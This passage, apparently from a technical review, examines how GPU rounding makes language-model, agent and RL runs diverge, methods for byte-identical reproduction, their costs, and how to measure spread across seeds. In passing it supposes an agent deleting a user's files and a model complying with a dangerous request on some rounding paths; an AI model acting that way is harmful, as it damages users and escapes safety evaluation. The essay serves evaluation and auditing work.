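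The risk of divergence is concentrated at a few near-ties, which occur at the same places every time. The split at token 103 separated only eight answers from the rest, so most of the variety must have come from later near-ties. An average flip rate helps estimate how many episodes will diverge over a whole benchmark, but it is of little use for a single prompt.

Of the four main experiments in this section, this one gives the clearest evidence about the GPU, because it involved no tools or outside services and the differences disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, as the previous section described. But it used a single prompt, and both versions of the output are true (Queens is part of New York City), so it can't show how much a benchmark score would change.

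### Long reasoning on twelve configurations

Once a language model has picked a different token, that token becomes part of the input for everything after it, so the two runs now differ in their input and not just in rounding. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, which gives their runs many tokens over which to diverge.

Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with greedy decoding. They ran each model in twelve configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). One benchmark was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

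In bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on those problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,190 tokens for the average problem. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were zero. The two ordinary models, whose answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, had standard deviations below two percentage points in accuracy and about 210 tokens or less in length.

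The paper's abstract describes these results as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations is larger than readers might assume. However, each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points.

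The zeros in 32-bit arithmetic are good evidence that rounding caused the differences. But the twelve runs used twelve different configurations, so the 9.15 points are not an estimate of how much a same-seed rerun would vary on a fixed stack. The variation might be much smaller in a lab that always uses the same GPUs and batch size, but it could reach the full 9.15 points in one that rents whatever hardware is available.

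The paper also makes a weaker claim about sampling. It measured average accuracy over 16 sampled runs of each AIME problem in six configurations, and attributes most of the variation between configurations to limited precision. For the same reasoning model, the standard deviation across configurations was 1.72 points in bfloat16 and 1.18 in 32-bit arithmetic. With 64 runs, bfloat16 had the smaller standard deviation, at 0.37 points compared with 0.74.

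Ordinary sampling noise could explain all of this. With sixteen attempts at each of 30 problems, random draws alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. If precision were the main cause, the 32-bit figures should have been close to zero, as they were under greedy choice.

### Feedback through the task environment

An agent's actions also change what it observes next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one agent on a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues in software projects and unit tests check their fixes. The agent had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Sampling was off, and the first 93 tokens of the two runs were the same.

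At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first then searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory, so the tool returned different results. The first run inserted its new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed. The second found the right place and passed.

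If an agent samples, its random stream can push the two runs further apart. Suppose it uses one random number per token and writes a 40-token note in one run and a 43-token note in the other. The second run is three numbers ahead in the stream from then on, so even if both runs later reach the same situation, they use different random numbers there.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this affects scores. They tested three models in each of two scaffolds (the programs that pass a model's commands to its tools and return the results), both with sampling on and at temperature 0, which turns sampling off. They ran each of the twelve setups ten times on the benchmark's 500 tasks, for 60,000 episodes in total. The table gives the mean share of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs.

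| Model | Scaffold | Sampling on | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

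Turning sampling off (temperature 0) did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents. The spread was larger for four of them, though ten runs are too few to show that the increase is real. Turning sampling off also lowered DeepSWE-preview's performance by 11 to 15 percentage points. A team that does this to get repeatable scores may therefore test a much worse agent without making its scores more repeatable.

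Turning sampling off delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 with sampling and at token 56 without it. For Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, the median moved from token 9 to token 32.

These runs repeated one configuration, so they are much closer than Yuan's to what a team would see if it reran its own evaluation. But we can't attribute all of the spread to the GPU. Devstral-2 ran on the servers of its developer, Mistral, where outsiders can't see the hardware or the other requests. The other two models ran on the researchers' own GPUs, but their tools ran real commands, which may take a different amount of time or return different output on a second run.

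In the Django example, the two runs split while the model was still reasoning about its first step, before any tool had returned anything, so a tool can't have started the split. The median split at token 32 or 56 suggests that the same is true of many other pairs. The serving software and GPU therefore probably started most of the differences for the locally run models. The experiment can't show how much the tools added afterwards, because it had no condition with recorded tool responses or batch-invariant kernels.

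### Feedback through training data

In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions also determine the data it learns from. A changed action leads to a new observation, which enters the training data and makes the weights slightly different after the next update. Those weights can then change more actions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect, and their 2018 experiment remains useful because it switched on one source of nondeterminism at a time.

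They trained six groups of five networks on the Atari game Breakout, for 20 million steps each. One group was fully deterministic, and each of the others left a single source of nondeterminism uncontrolled. They tested each network by having it play greedily from the same 100 starting positions, except in the group with a random task environment, where they used 100 fixed seeds for the game's chance events instead. Any difference in score therefore came from the networks and not from luck in the test.

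| Source left uncontrolled | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean | Relative, best saved networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPU | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.41% | 6.22% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.69% | 21.49% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.85% | 11.42% |
| Task environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.65% | 25.96% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.61% | 23.61% |

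With every seed fixed, the GPU alone produced a relative standard deviation of 12.41%. The five networks in that group had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps before the rounding differences were large enough to change an action. Different initial weights produced a larger deviation, 43.61%, and they separate the runs from the start.

The 12.41% spread can be attributed to GPU operations with some confidence, because the deterministic group had no spread. Its size is much less certain: if the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval from five runs stretches from about 7% to 36%. The ranking is also uncertain, because minibatch sampling has less spread than the GPU in the final networks but more than three times as much in the best saved ones. The paper attributes this to one unusually good network.

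The percentages can also mislead. The random task environment has a high percentage mainly because its mean score is so low, and its spread in points is smaller than the GPU's. The five runs behind the 146.7 in the top row are copies of one run, which may have had a lucky seed, so that score is not evidence that deterministic training works better. These results come from one game on 2018 software. They show that rounding can grow into a visible difference in skill, but not how large that difference typically is in current systems.

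A version of this problem can arise within a single run of reinforcement learning for language models, which usually uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. If the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same tokens, so the trainer updates one policy using answers sampled from a slightly different one.

Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model on maths problems under three conditions. The reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for the mismatch. Training went smoothly with a standard correction that reweights the data, and also with no correction when the two programs produced identical bits. The article plots only one run per condition, so it is evidence that a numerical mismatch can ruin training, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

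### When the differences stay harmless

Most steps are far from a flip. In the school maths test, the median gap between the top two logits was 6.25. Half of the flips happened at a gap of 0.125 or less, and none at a gap above 0.5. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how susceptible a model is to flips, because its token probabilities show how often the top two tokens were nearly tied. This takes much less compute than repeating the run fifty times, but it only works if the log includes the probabilities.

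Training can widen the gaps somewhat. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty for near-ties when they fine-tuned their model, and the share of maths answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at a median gap of 0.125, because training doesn't change the hardware's rounding.

Short episodes are less likely to diverge because they contain fewer steps. A policy that makes one choice, such as a classifier that labels a message, can flip only once, and its answer doesn't affect its later inputs.

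On some tasks, outputs can also diverge with little effect on the score. Across Yuan and colleagues' twelve bfloat16 configurations, solutions to over 90% of the MATH500 problems diverged somewhere, yet accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Two solutions can use different words and reach the same number. Part of the stability may instead come from cancellation, since accuracy doesn't change if five answers go from right to wrong and another five go from wrong to right.

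Small errors can also stay small when the output is continuous. Conde and colleagues found that running SDXL, an image generator that refines a whole picture gradually, in batches changed every image, but in one set of 256 comparisons the average change was only 1.85 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. SDXL doesn't choose between tokens, so the error had no such choice to flip. Errors should also stay small in a robot policy that outputs a motor force, at least until the force determines something abrupt, like whether a gripper holds an object or drops it.

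Another image model, HiDream-O1, produced the same images alone and in batches in two of its three number formats. Most of the images that changed were equally valid, but some batched images were visibly worse, including some for prompts with digits and counters. Such prompts allow less variation than a brick wall does, because a scoreboard has to show the correct score. A policy that is nearly undecided between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it has just as little room for error.

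## What byte-identical reproduction requires, costs and proves

Near-ties between actions would not make runs diverge if every run rounded the same way. Engineers can now ensure this for many learned policies, including language models, but no single setting is enough. Every part of the stack that might group the terms of a sum differently between runs has to use a fixed grouping, which slows computation.

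### Deterministic settings in PyTorch

PyTorch's main setting for determinism is `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. It switches normally nondeterministic operations to deterministic versions where those exist, as they do for convolution and `index_add`, and raises an error where they don't. For example, training a network that upsamples by bilinear interpolation on a GPU fails because the backward pass of that operation has no deterministic version.

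The error enforces determinism by stopping the run. With `warn_only=True`, PyTorch instead prints a warning and uses the nondeterministic version of the operation, so the run finishes but may give different weights next time. Warn-only mode is convenient for finding nondeterministic operations, but someone has to read the warnings, because a run can complete with such operations in it.

Some tools use warn-only mode anyway. NVIDIA's TAO training toolkit turns it on by default and separately makes standard attention use the deterministic "math" backend. Users of one other kind of attention have to set another flag themselves.

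Strict mode has gaps too. It can't detect when a program writes to an array whose entries share memory, where several values may be written to the same location in any order. PyTorch's developers also tell users of CUDA 10.2 or later to set the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` for NVIDIA's matrix library.

The right settings can change with the software. drisspg (2025) corrected earlier guidance for PyTorch's FlexAttention. That guidance had worked for the forward pass, but the backward pass needed one more setting. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reports that some models stopped repeating their results after an upgrade, and traces this to a new kernel for the backward pass of embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). The user couldn't find the operation on PyTorch's list of affected operations, though it appears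 there now.

### Kernels that add in the same order for every batch

These settings make a program produce the same output when it gets the same full input. They don't make it batch-invariant, so a language-model server can still return different results for the same request depending on what else is in its batch.

Thinking Machines solved this by making each kernel always group its sums the same way. For matrix products, it compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every batch size, even when another would have been faster. This made the products about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's library, and the slowdown was larger for very small batches.

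Attention was harder, because its kernels often have to split long sums across cores. The usual kernel divides the earlier tokens evenly among however many cores it uses. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, each core gets 250. When the server is busier, the kernel might use two cores with 500 tokens each, which groups the sum differently.

Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces. With pieces of 256 tokens, a 1,000-token text always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. Fixing the number of pieces wouldn't solve the problem, because their size would still depend on how much text the server handles in one pass.

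SGLang, another program for serving language models, adopted these kernels and added a repeatable way to sample. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains, PyTorch's usual sampling function isn't deterministic when requests share a batch. SGLang instead computes a noise value $g_i$ for each candidate token by hashing the seed, and picks the token with the highest total:

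$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + g_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's logit. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the policy picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The policy still samples, but the same input and seed give the same token.

### Repeating a reinforcement-learning run

Training a language model by reinforcement learning involves several programs at once: one generates answers, one may score them, and one updates the weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe how the training library verl makes two such runs match. It needs five layers of control, and leaving out any one of them can break the match:

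- The PyTorch layer seeds every generator, turns on deterministic operations and stops cuDNN from choosing algorithms by timing them.
- verl sets certain environment variables before any worker process starts and passes them to all the workers. One of them fixes Python's hash function, which otherwise gives different values each time the program starts.
- vLLM, which generates the answers, runs in its batch-invariant mode and restarts its random generator from a set seed for every request.
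- Each request gets a fixed priority and a fixed name. When two servers are equally busy, verl uses a hash of the name to choose between them, so the same request goes to the same server.
- If a reward model scores the answers, it handles one request at a time, because the vLLM function it uses doesn't support batch invariance.

The PyTorch layer in verl uses warn-only mode, so "full determinism" holds only if every operation in the model has a deterministic version, which the software doesn't enforce. slime, a training library that works with SGLang, uses the strict setting. It also replaces FlashAttention-3 with FlashAttention-2 to get a deterministic backward pass, and makes GPUs always add up their results by the same method. LMSYS reports that two separate runs with Qwen3-8B then produced identical training curves.

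A related project made two programs, rather than two runs, produce identical results. Training can collapse when the program that generates answers rounds numbers differently from the one that trains the model on them. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers checked every kernel in the forward pass of a small Qwen model until vLLM and the training program TorchTitan matched bit for bit. Over 100 steps, the matched version reached a higher reward than the unmatched one. A small edit to either program's copy of the model code can break the match.

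### Correcting the differences afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs to be repeatable. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating text with the ordinary fast kernels and checking it afterwards.

Suppose the server has generated 32 tokens. It feeds them back through the same model in a single fixed-size pass and compares the model's choices with the original tokens. If they all match, the server releases them to the user. If the tenth differs, it keeps the first nine, takes the tenth from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. The server also replaces the keys and values it had stored for the earlier tokens with those from the checking pass, because small errors in the stored keys and values could affect later tokens.

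The checking pass is repeatable because most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. It is also fast, because the model can process 32 known tokens in parallel but generates new ones one at a time. Every check settles at least one token, so generation always moves forward.

Larger windows lead to more recomputation because one mismatch discards everything after it. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the server recomputed 6.81% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.41% with 256-token windows. But small windows use the GPU poorly, so Gond and colleagues check short windows from several requests together, which works because the kernels are position-invariant. With eight requests and 64 tokens from each, the server recomputed at most 10.97% of tokens across eight workloads, and usually under 3%.

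### The same bits on different GPUs

All of these methods assume that every run uses the same kind of GPU. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast reduces the differences in results between GPUs by storing weights in 16 bits but computing in 32. Cooper and colleagues found that with LayerCast, the generated text differed between an A100, an L40S and an H100 on at most 0.51% of problems, compared with 31% to 100% for ordinary bfloat16. The numbers computed with LayerCast still rarely matched exactly.

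Cooper and colleagues also measured how often the top two tokens were nearly tied, and found that the share of tokens that rounding error could flip falls in proportion to the size of the error. Reducing the error to a tenth reduces the flips to about a tenth, but no level of precision eliminates them.

Their own system, ReproFuse, instead chooses each kernel from the matrix sizes alone and adds partial sums in a fixed order. It also avoids tensor cores and uses only the ordinary multiply-and-add instruction, whose result an international standard defines to the last bit. With ReproFuse, the seven matrix products that had differed under NVIDIA's library gave identical bits on the three GPUs.

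The generated text matched across the GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the output for one maths problem differed by a single token. ReproFuse doesn't control attention, and in the model's first layer the H100's attention output differed from the others by about six parts in a hundred million. This difference grew through the later layers until it reached an exact tie.

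Behaviour was nearly identical across GPUs, but the bytes were not identical throughout. The gap between the top two tokens had the same bits on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4% of positions. In comparisons with the H100, it matched at only 9.6% of positions, even though almost all of the text was the same.

### Checking the match with hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one bit of the file almost certainly changes the string. Two teams can therefore check whether their copies of a model are byte-identical by comparing hashes, even if the model has billions of weights.

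For a training run, the team can hash the weights at regular intervals to find where two runs diverge, which comparing only the final weights would not show. If the hashes match at step 10,000 and differ at step 11,000, the fault occurred between those steps, and the team can repeat just that stretch with more frequent checks.

An episode's hash should cover the observation, the policy's scores, the action and the reward at every step. Leaving out the scores makes the check much weaker, because the text can match even when the numbers behind it differ, as the H100 comparison shows. The hash should use the scores' raw bytes, because rounding them to four decimals hides small differences.

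A test of byte-identical reproduction has to be able to detect nondeterminism. Sending one prompt twice to an idle server may give matching hashes even without batch-invariant kernels, because the batch is the same both times. LMSYS deliberately varied the batch over 50 trials, using different batch sizes, mixtures of short and long prompts, and prompts that shared an opening. In normal mode, one group of prompts produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while in deterministic mode every group produced only one. The normal-mode results are needed to show that the test was hard enough.

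verl's own end-to-end test is less demanding. It trains a model with half a billion parameters twice on two GPUs and compares the reward curves, using five training steps in the example command. Rewards are a coarse measure, since many slightly different models can get the same number of answers right. In Nagarajan and colleagues' Atari experiment, rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change an action. Matching curves over five steps are therefore weak evidence about a long run, and comparing weights would be a better test.

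Hashes also let outsiders confirm a result. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants independent bodies to retrain or rerun openly released AI systems and publish the hashes. The idea comes from "reproducible builds" in ordinary software, where anyone using the same source code and tools should get a bit-for-bit identical program.

### What it costs

Developers report the slowdown from determinism in different units, so the figures are hard to compare. In Thinking Machines' test, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds and the deterministic version took 42 (an earlier version took 55). That is about 62% more time, or 38% less throughput (work done per second). Hatta gives the 61.5% as a loss of throughput, which makes the loss look much larger than it was. The table gives each slowdown both ways, with one figure converted from the other where necessary.

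| Measured by | Test | Extra time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM, Qwen3-8B on one GPU; 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens | 62% | 38% |
| LMSYS | SGLang, Qwen3-8B on one H200; 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens in and out; average of two attention backends | 34% | 26% |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B on H100s; eight workloads of 4,096 requests | 32% to 56% | 24% to 36% |
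| Hu and colleagues | verl, typical training run without a reward model | 11% to 43% | 10% to 30% |
| vLLM | Matched training and generation, Qwen3 1.7B on one machine, without compilation | 140% | 58% |

The rows don't show which software is best. LMSYS presents its 34% as an improvement on Thinking Machines' 62%, but its test used much longer answers and different serving software. The 2.4-fold slowdown in the last row comes from an early demonstration in which the two programs took turns, without the compiler that vLLM normally relies on. verl doesn't name the hardware or model behind its range, and the slowdown can be much greater with a reward model, which handles one request at a time.

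Deterministic mode can increase response times more than it reduces throughput. Gond and colleagues sent requests to SGLang at 12 per second, and the median response time rose from 2.15 seconds in normal mode to 4.64 in deterministic mode. At 18 per second, it rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, probably because requests arrived faster than the slower server could process them. The delay matters less for an overnight evaluation than for a service with people waiting.

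A single request that requires determinism can also slow down the others in its batch. With 11 requests in progress, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode but only about 415 when one of the 11 required determinism, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. LLM-42 generated 911 in the same situation. Even when every request required determinism, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

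ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Both methods give up the speed of 16-bit tensor cores. Without them, an H100 loses its main advantage, and most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100 when generating text.

### Where it still fails

vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the supported hardware, which includes recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and a few dozen models that its developers have tested. Other models may work, but the user would have to check. When a model is split across several GPUs, the guarantee doesn't yet cover arrays of certain awkward sizes, though none of the tested models has them.

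A bigger gap is that verl supports full determinism only when the model gives a single answer, not in conversations where the model calls tools between turns. Hu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that verl's code for tool use gives each conversation a random name and no fixed priority, which programmers could change. The second is that tools take a different amount of time on each run, so requests reach the server in a different order. Hu and colleagues consider this second problem inherent to agents that use tools.

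If the kernels are batch-invariant, a request's arrival time shouldn't affect its result. In verl it can, because each server adds its own number to the seed, and a request that arrives at a different time may go to a different server and get different random draws. Attaching the seed to the request would remove that cause. A tool that returns different text on the second run would still break the match, and the only remedy is to record its responses and replay them.

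People who test a hosted model can't use most of these methods, because the provider controls the stack. LLM-42 has an option to mark a single request as deterministic, and a provider could offer a similar option, but the customer would still depend on the provider to keep the stack unchanged.

Real robots can't repeat a run exactly either, because nobody can reset the friction and lighting to the same values. Exact reruns can also stop working on computers that a team controls, because PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases. Repeating a run in five years may therefore require keeping a computer from today.

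### Whether trust requires an exact rerun

Gond and colleagues list safety audits and evaluation runs among the tasks that require bit-level reproducibility. Behind claims like this is an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should trust a result that other people can't check.
2. Checking a computed result means running the computation again.
3. If the second run differs at all, the check has failed.
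4. Therefore a result is trustworthy only if others can regenerate it exactly.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and Hatta argues that it is especially strong for AI because nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading its parameters. Hatta concludes that such a model can only be audited procedurally, by confirming that the declared data, code and settings produce the published model. Matching hashes would be excellent evidence that they do.

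Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, rejects the second premise. He regards an exact repeat as the weakest way to confirm a finding, and writes that "one should replicate the result not the experiment." His example is the speed of light. In 1671, Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. Bradley's work in 1729, which used changes in the apparent positions of stars, convinced most of them. Repeating Rømer's observations with the same telescope would not have ruled out the rival explanations.

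The example shows that we can trust a general claim without an exact rerun. If one training method beats another only with a particular library version and seed, few people will care about the result, so an independent implementation is the better test. But many claims in a safety evaluation are about one policy. If an agent deleted a user's files in episode 412, an independent experiment can't confirm it. The evidence is the record of that episode, and an exact rerun can show that the record is genuine.

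Horace He's article at Thinking Machines gives the third premise some support. He describes how engineers excuse small numerical differences because their systems are random anyway, or loosen the tolerance on a failing test until it passes. "We reject this defeatism," he writes, because the causes can be understood and fixed. The mismatch between training and generation is a good example.

This is a good reason to investigate a difference, but not to reject every result that has one. If an agent solves 63.5% of tasks in one set of runs and 63.9% in the next, the second set confirms the first for almost any practical purpose. Hatta accepts a version of this too, saying that where exactness isn't feasible at scale, the developer should state a numerical tolerance and the statistical test for meeting it. The third premise is therefore false, so the argument doesn't establish its "only if" claim.

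Drummond and He disagree less than their language suggests, because Drummond is concerned with whether a scientific claim is true and He with whether engineers understand their own system. They do disagree about whether exact replication is worth the effort. Drummond calls it "not worth having", expects it to serve at best as a check for fraud, and doubts that fraud is common enough to justify the work. That is too dismissive for learned policies, where exact reruns have uses other than detecting fraud.

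### What an exact rerun is good for

Byte-identical reproduction is most clearly useful for replaying a rare failure. If an agent does something dangerous in one episode out of 1,000, a team that reruns it with fresh randomness needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. With a deterministic stack and saved seeds and tool responses, the team only needs to rerun the episode that failed. It can then stop at the critical step and inspect the network's internal state, or change one sentence of the prompt to see how the agent's behavior changes.

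To reproduce a failure exactly, the team must have turned determinism on before it happened. If they did not, a saved transcript is a partial substitute. They can feed the recorded text back through the model and read the probability of each token, much as LLM-42's checking pass does. The probabilities may be very slightly off, but they will usually show whether the dangerous choice was nearly tied with another or clearly more probable.

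Byte-identical reproduction also helps with regression testing. A developer who tidies up the training code can run it before and after the edit and compare hashes. If they match, the edit changed nothing in that run, a conclusion that would otherwise take many runs and still be uncertain. A mismatch doesn't show how much the change matters, because swapping two additions can change the hash just as a serious bug can.

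Nagarajan and colleagues emphasise a third use, tracing false positives. Suppose a paper reports that a new method doubles the score, and a second team can't get the same result. Without an exact rerun, the two teams may argue for months about library versions and undocumented tricks. An exact rerun is most useful when the original claim is false, because the second team can regenerate the original score, then change the seed and see the advantage disappear.

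### What identical copies cannot show

Ten byte-identical runs have a standard deviation of zero. This can look like great precision, but they contain the information of one run. If each run's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two runs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean of $n$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

Averaging ten independent runs ($\rho = 0$) cuts the variance of the mean to $\sigma^2/10$, while averaging identical copies ($\rho = 1$) leaves it at $\sigma^2$, however many copies there are.

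The same mistake is possible within one evaluation. Nagarajan and colleagues used 100 different starting positions. With only one, a greedy policy in the deterministic version of their Atari game would have played the same episode 100 times. Even with all 100 positions, the curve for the deterministic runs was more jagged than the others, and scores from single starting positions jumped sharply from one test to the next. If they had stopped training at a different test, they could have reported a noticeably different score and reproduced it just as exactly.

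A deterministic stack also follows the same one of many possible rounding paths every time, but that path isn't selected for accuracy. Cooper and colleagues compared ReproFuse and LayerCast with a 64-bit calculation and found errors of about the same size. Thinking Machines' kernels reduced 80 different answers about Feynman to one, without making that answer more correct than the other 79.

This matters when the tested stack differs from the one people use. A model might comply with a dangerous request on eight of every 1,000 rounding paths and refuse on the rest. On a deterministic stack with sampling off, it will probably refuse all 1,000 times. If the company then serves the model in the faster normal mode, some users may get the compliant responses. The deterministic test was accurate for its own stack, but it missed a risk that a nondeterministic test had some chance of finding.

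An exact rerun repeats every mistake in the original. If the scoring script counts a crashed episode as a safe one, the second run will make the same error and the hashes will still match. An exact rerun also repeats a lucky choice of seed. Suppose a training method produces a safe policy on only 20% of seeds. A developer who tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes, and can publish that seed with the code, weights and hashes. Anyone who reruns it will get the same safe policy and learn nothing about the seeds that failed.

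## Which runs the spread is measured over

Evaluators can learn how reliable a training method is only from runs that differ, and runs can differ in several ways. Suppose a team tests an agent on 100 episodes and reports its score as 70, plus or minus the standard deviation "over seeds". The standard deviation might be 6.3 points if the team trained several agents from different training seeds, 2.1 if it tested one agent on several fresh sets of 100 episodes, and 0.5 if it reran the same 100 episodes with every seed fixed. All three figures, which come from the worked example below, can describe the same agent on the same stack, so a method reported as "70 ± 0.5 over seeds" may next produce a policy that scores 60.

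### What each spread describes

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses "agent" for one trained individual and "algorithm" for the process that produces a set of them. It compares agents to lab rats tested in a maze, and the algorithm to their subspecies. A researcher who wants to describe the subspecies averages over many rats, because any one rat may be unusually bad-tempered. Timing a single rat on 100 different days would describe that rat well but reveal very little about its subspecies.

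| What changes between runs | What the spread shows | What a claim can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | How much the policies from one method differ | A training method |
| Evaluation seed or task | How much one policy's results vary across situations | One fixed set of weights |
| Nothing (same-seed reruns) | Nondeterminism | One configuration: these weights, seeds, tasks and stack |

Which runs to measure the spread over depends on the claim. Someone who recommends a training method needs several training seeds, because readers will train policies of their own. A company that releases one model can leave out training seeds, because its users will use only that model, but it still needs to cover the range of tasks they will use it for.

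The spread over repeated runs of one benchmark does not include variation from the choice of tasks. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 coding tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across ten runs. Every run used the same tasks. If each run had drawn a new sample of 500 similar tasks, the standard deviation would have been about 2.2 points.

### How the variances combine

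Suppose the score of one run is the method's average plus three independent deviations due to the policy, the episode and the rerun, with variances $A$, $B$ and $C$ respectively. A team trains $S$ policies, tests each on its own set of $E$ episodes and runs every episode $R$ times.

A policy's own deviation appears in every one of its runs, so only more policies can average it out. There are $S \cdot E$ separate episode deviations and $S \cdot E \cdot R$ separate rerun deviations. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the grand mean is

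$$\frac{A}{S}+\frac{B}{S\,E}+\frac{C}{S\,E\,R}$$

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) derives a version of this formula with only two levels, training runs and episodes. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is how much the grand mean would vary if the team repeated the whole experiment.

Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points between training seeds, 20 between episodes and 5 between same-seed reruns, so that $A = 36$, $B = 400$ and $C = 25$. With one run per episode:

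| Training seeds | Episodes per seed | From policies | From episodes | From reruns | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.84 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 7.2 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.63 |

Episodes vary far more than policies do, but they contribute little to the standard error because there are 500 episodes and only five policies. With five seeds, running ten times as many episodes barely lowers the standard error, and no number of episodes can bring it below 2.68. Repeating each of the original 500 episodes ten times would lower it only from 2.84 to 2.83. Using twenty seeds with 25 episodes each lowers it much more with the same total number of episodes, but takes four times as much training.

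If training one policy takes as much compute as running $k$ episodes, the most efficient number of episodes per policy is about $\sqrt{k(B+C)/A}$. In this example, that is about 34 episodes when $k$ is 100 and 340 when $k$ is 10,000.

The variance between training runs and the variance between episodes both differ a lot from task to task. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* estimated them for five simulated control tasks, using ten training runs with ten episodes each. On the "walker" task, the standard deviation of the reward was about 283 between training runs and 44 between episodes. On "reacher" it was 188 between training runs and 420 between episodes. Increasing the episodes per run from 10 to 100 would lower the standard error by 0.1% on walker and 16% on reacher, while using ten times as many training runs would lower it by 68% on both.

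The term $C$ covers only nondeterminism in testing. If training is nondeterministic too, that variation is part of $A$, because a team normally trains each seed once and can't separate it from the effect of changing the seed. Nagarajan and colleagues could separate the two because they retrained with every seed fixed.

The formula also assumes that reruns of different episodes vary independently. If a provider updates its servers between two reruns, all the scores may shift together, and averaging over more episodes won't remove that shift.

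### Counting episodes as if they were policies

If a team runs five policies for 100 episodes each, treating the 500 scores as independent results understates the standard error. A single score has a variance of 36 + 400 + 25 = 461, so this calculation gives $\sqrt{461/500}$, or 0.96 points, about a third of the correct 2.84. The underestimate gets worse with more episodes per policy. With 1,000 each, the calculation gives 0.30 points when the correct figure is 2.70.

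Scores from one policy are correlated because they all reflect that policy's strengths and weaknesses. Here the correlation is 36/461, or 0.078. As with the identical copies in the previous section, correlation multiplies the variance of a policy's average by $1+(E-1)\rho$, so over 100 episodes even this small correlation multiplies it by 8.7. The 500 episodes therefore estimate the mean about as precisely as 57 episodes from 57 separately trained policies.

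The remedy is to average each policy's episodes first, then compute the spread across those averages. In the example, the five averages would have a standard deviation of about 6.3, and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives 2.84, with no need to estimate $A$, $B$ and $C$.

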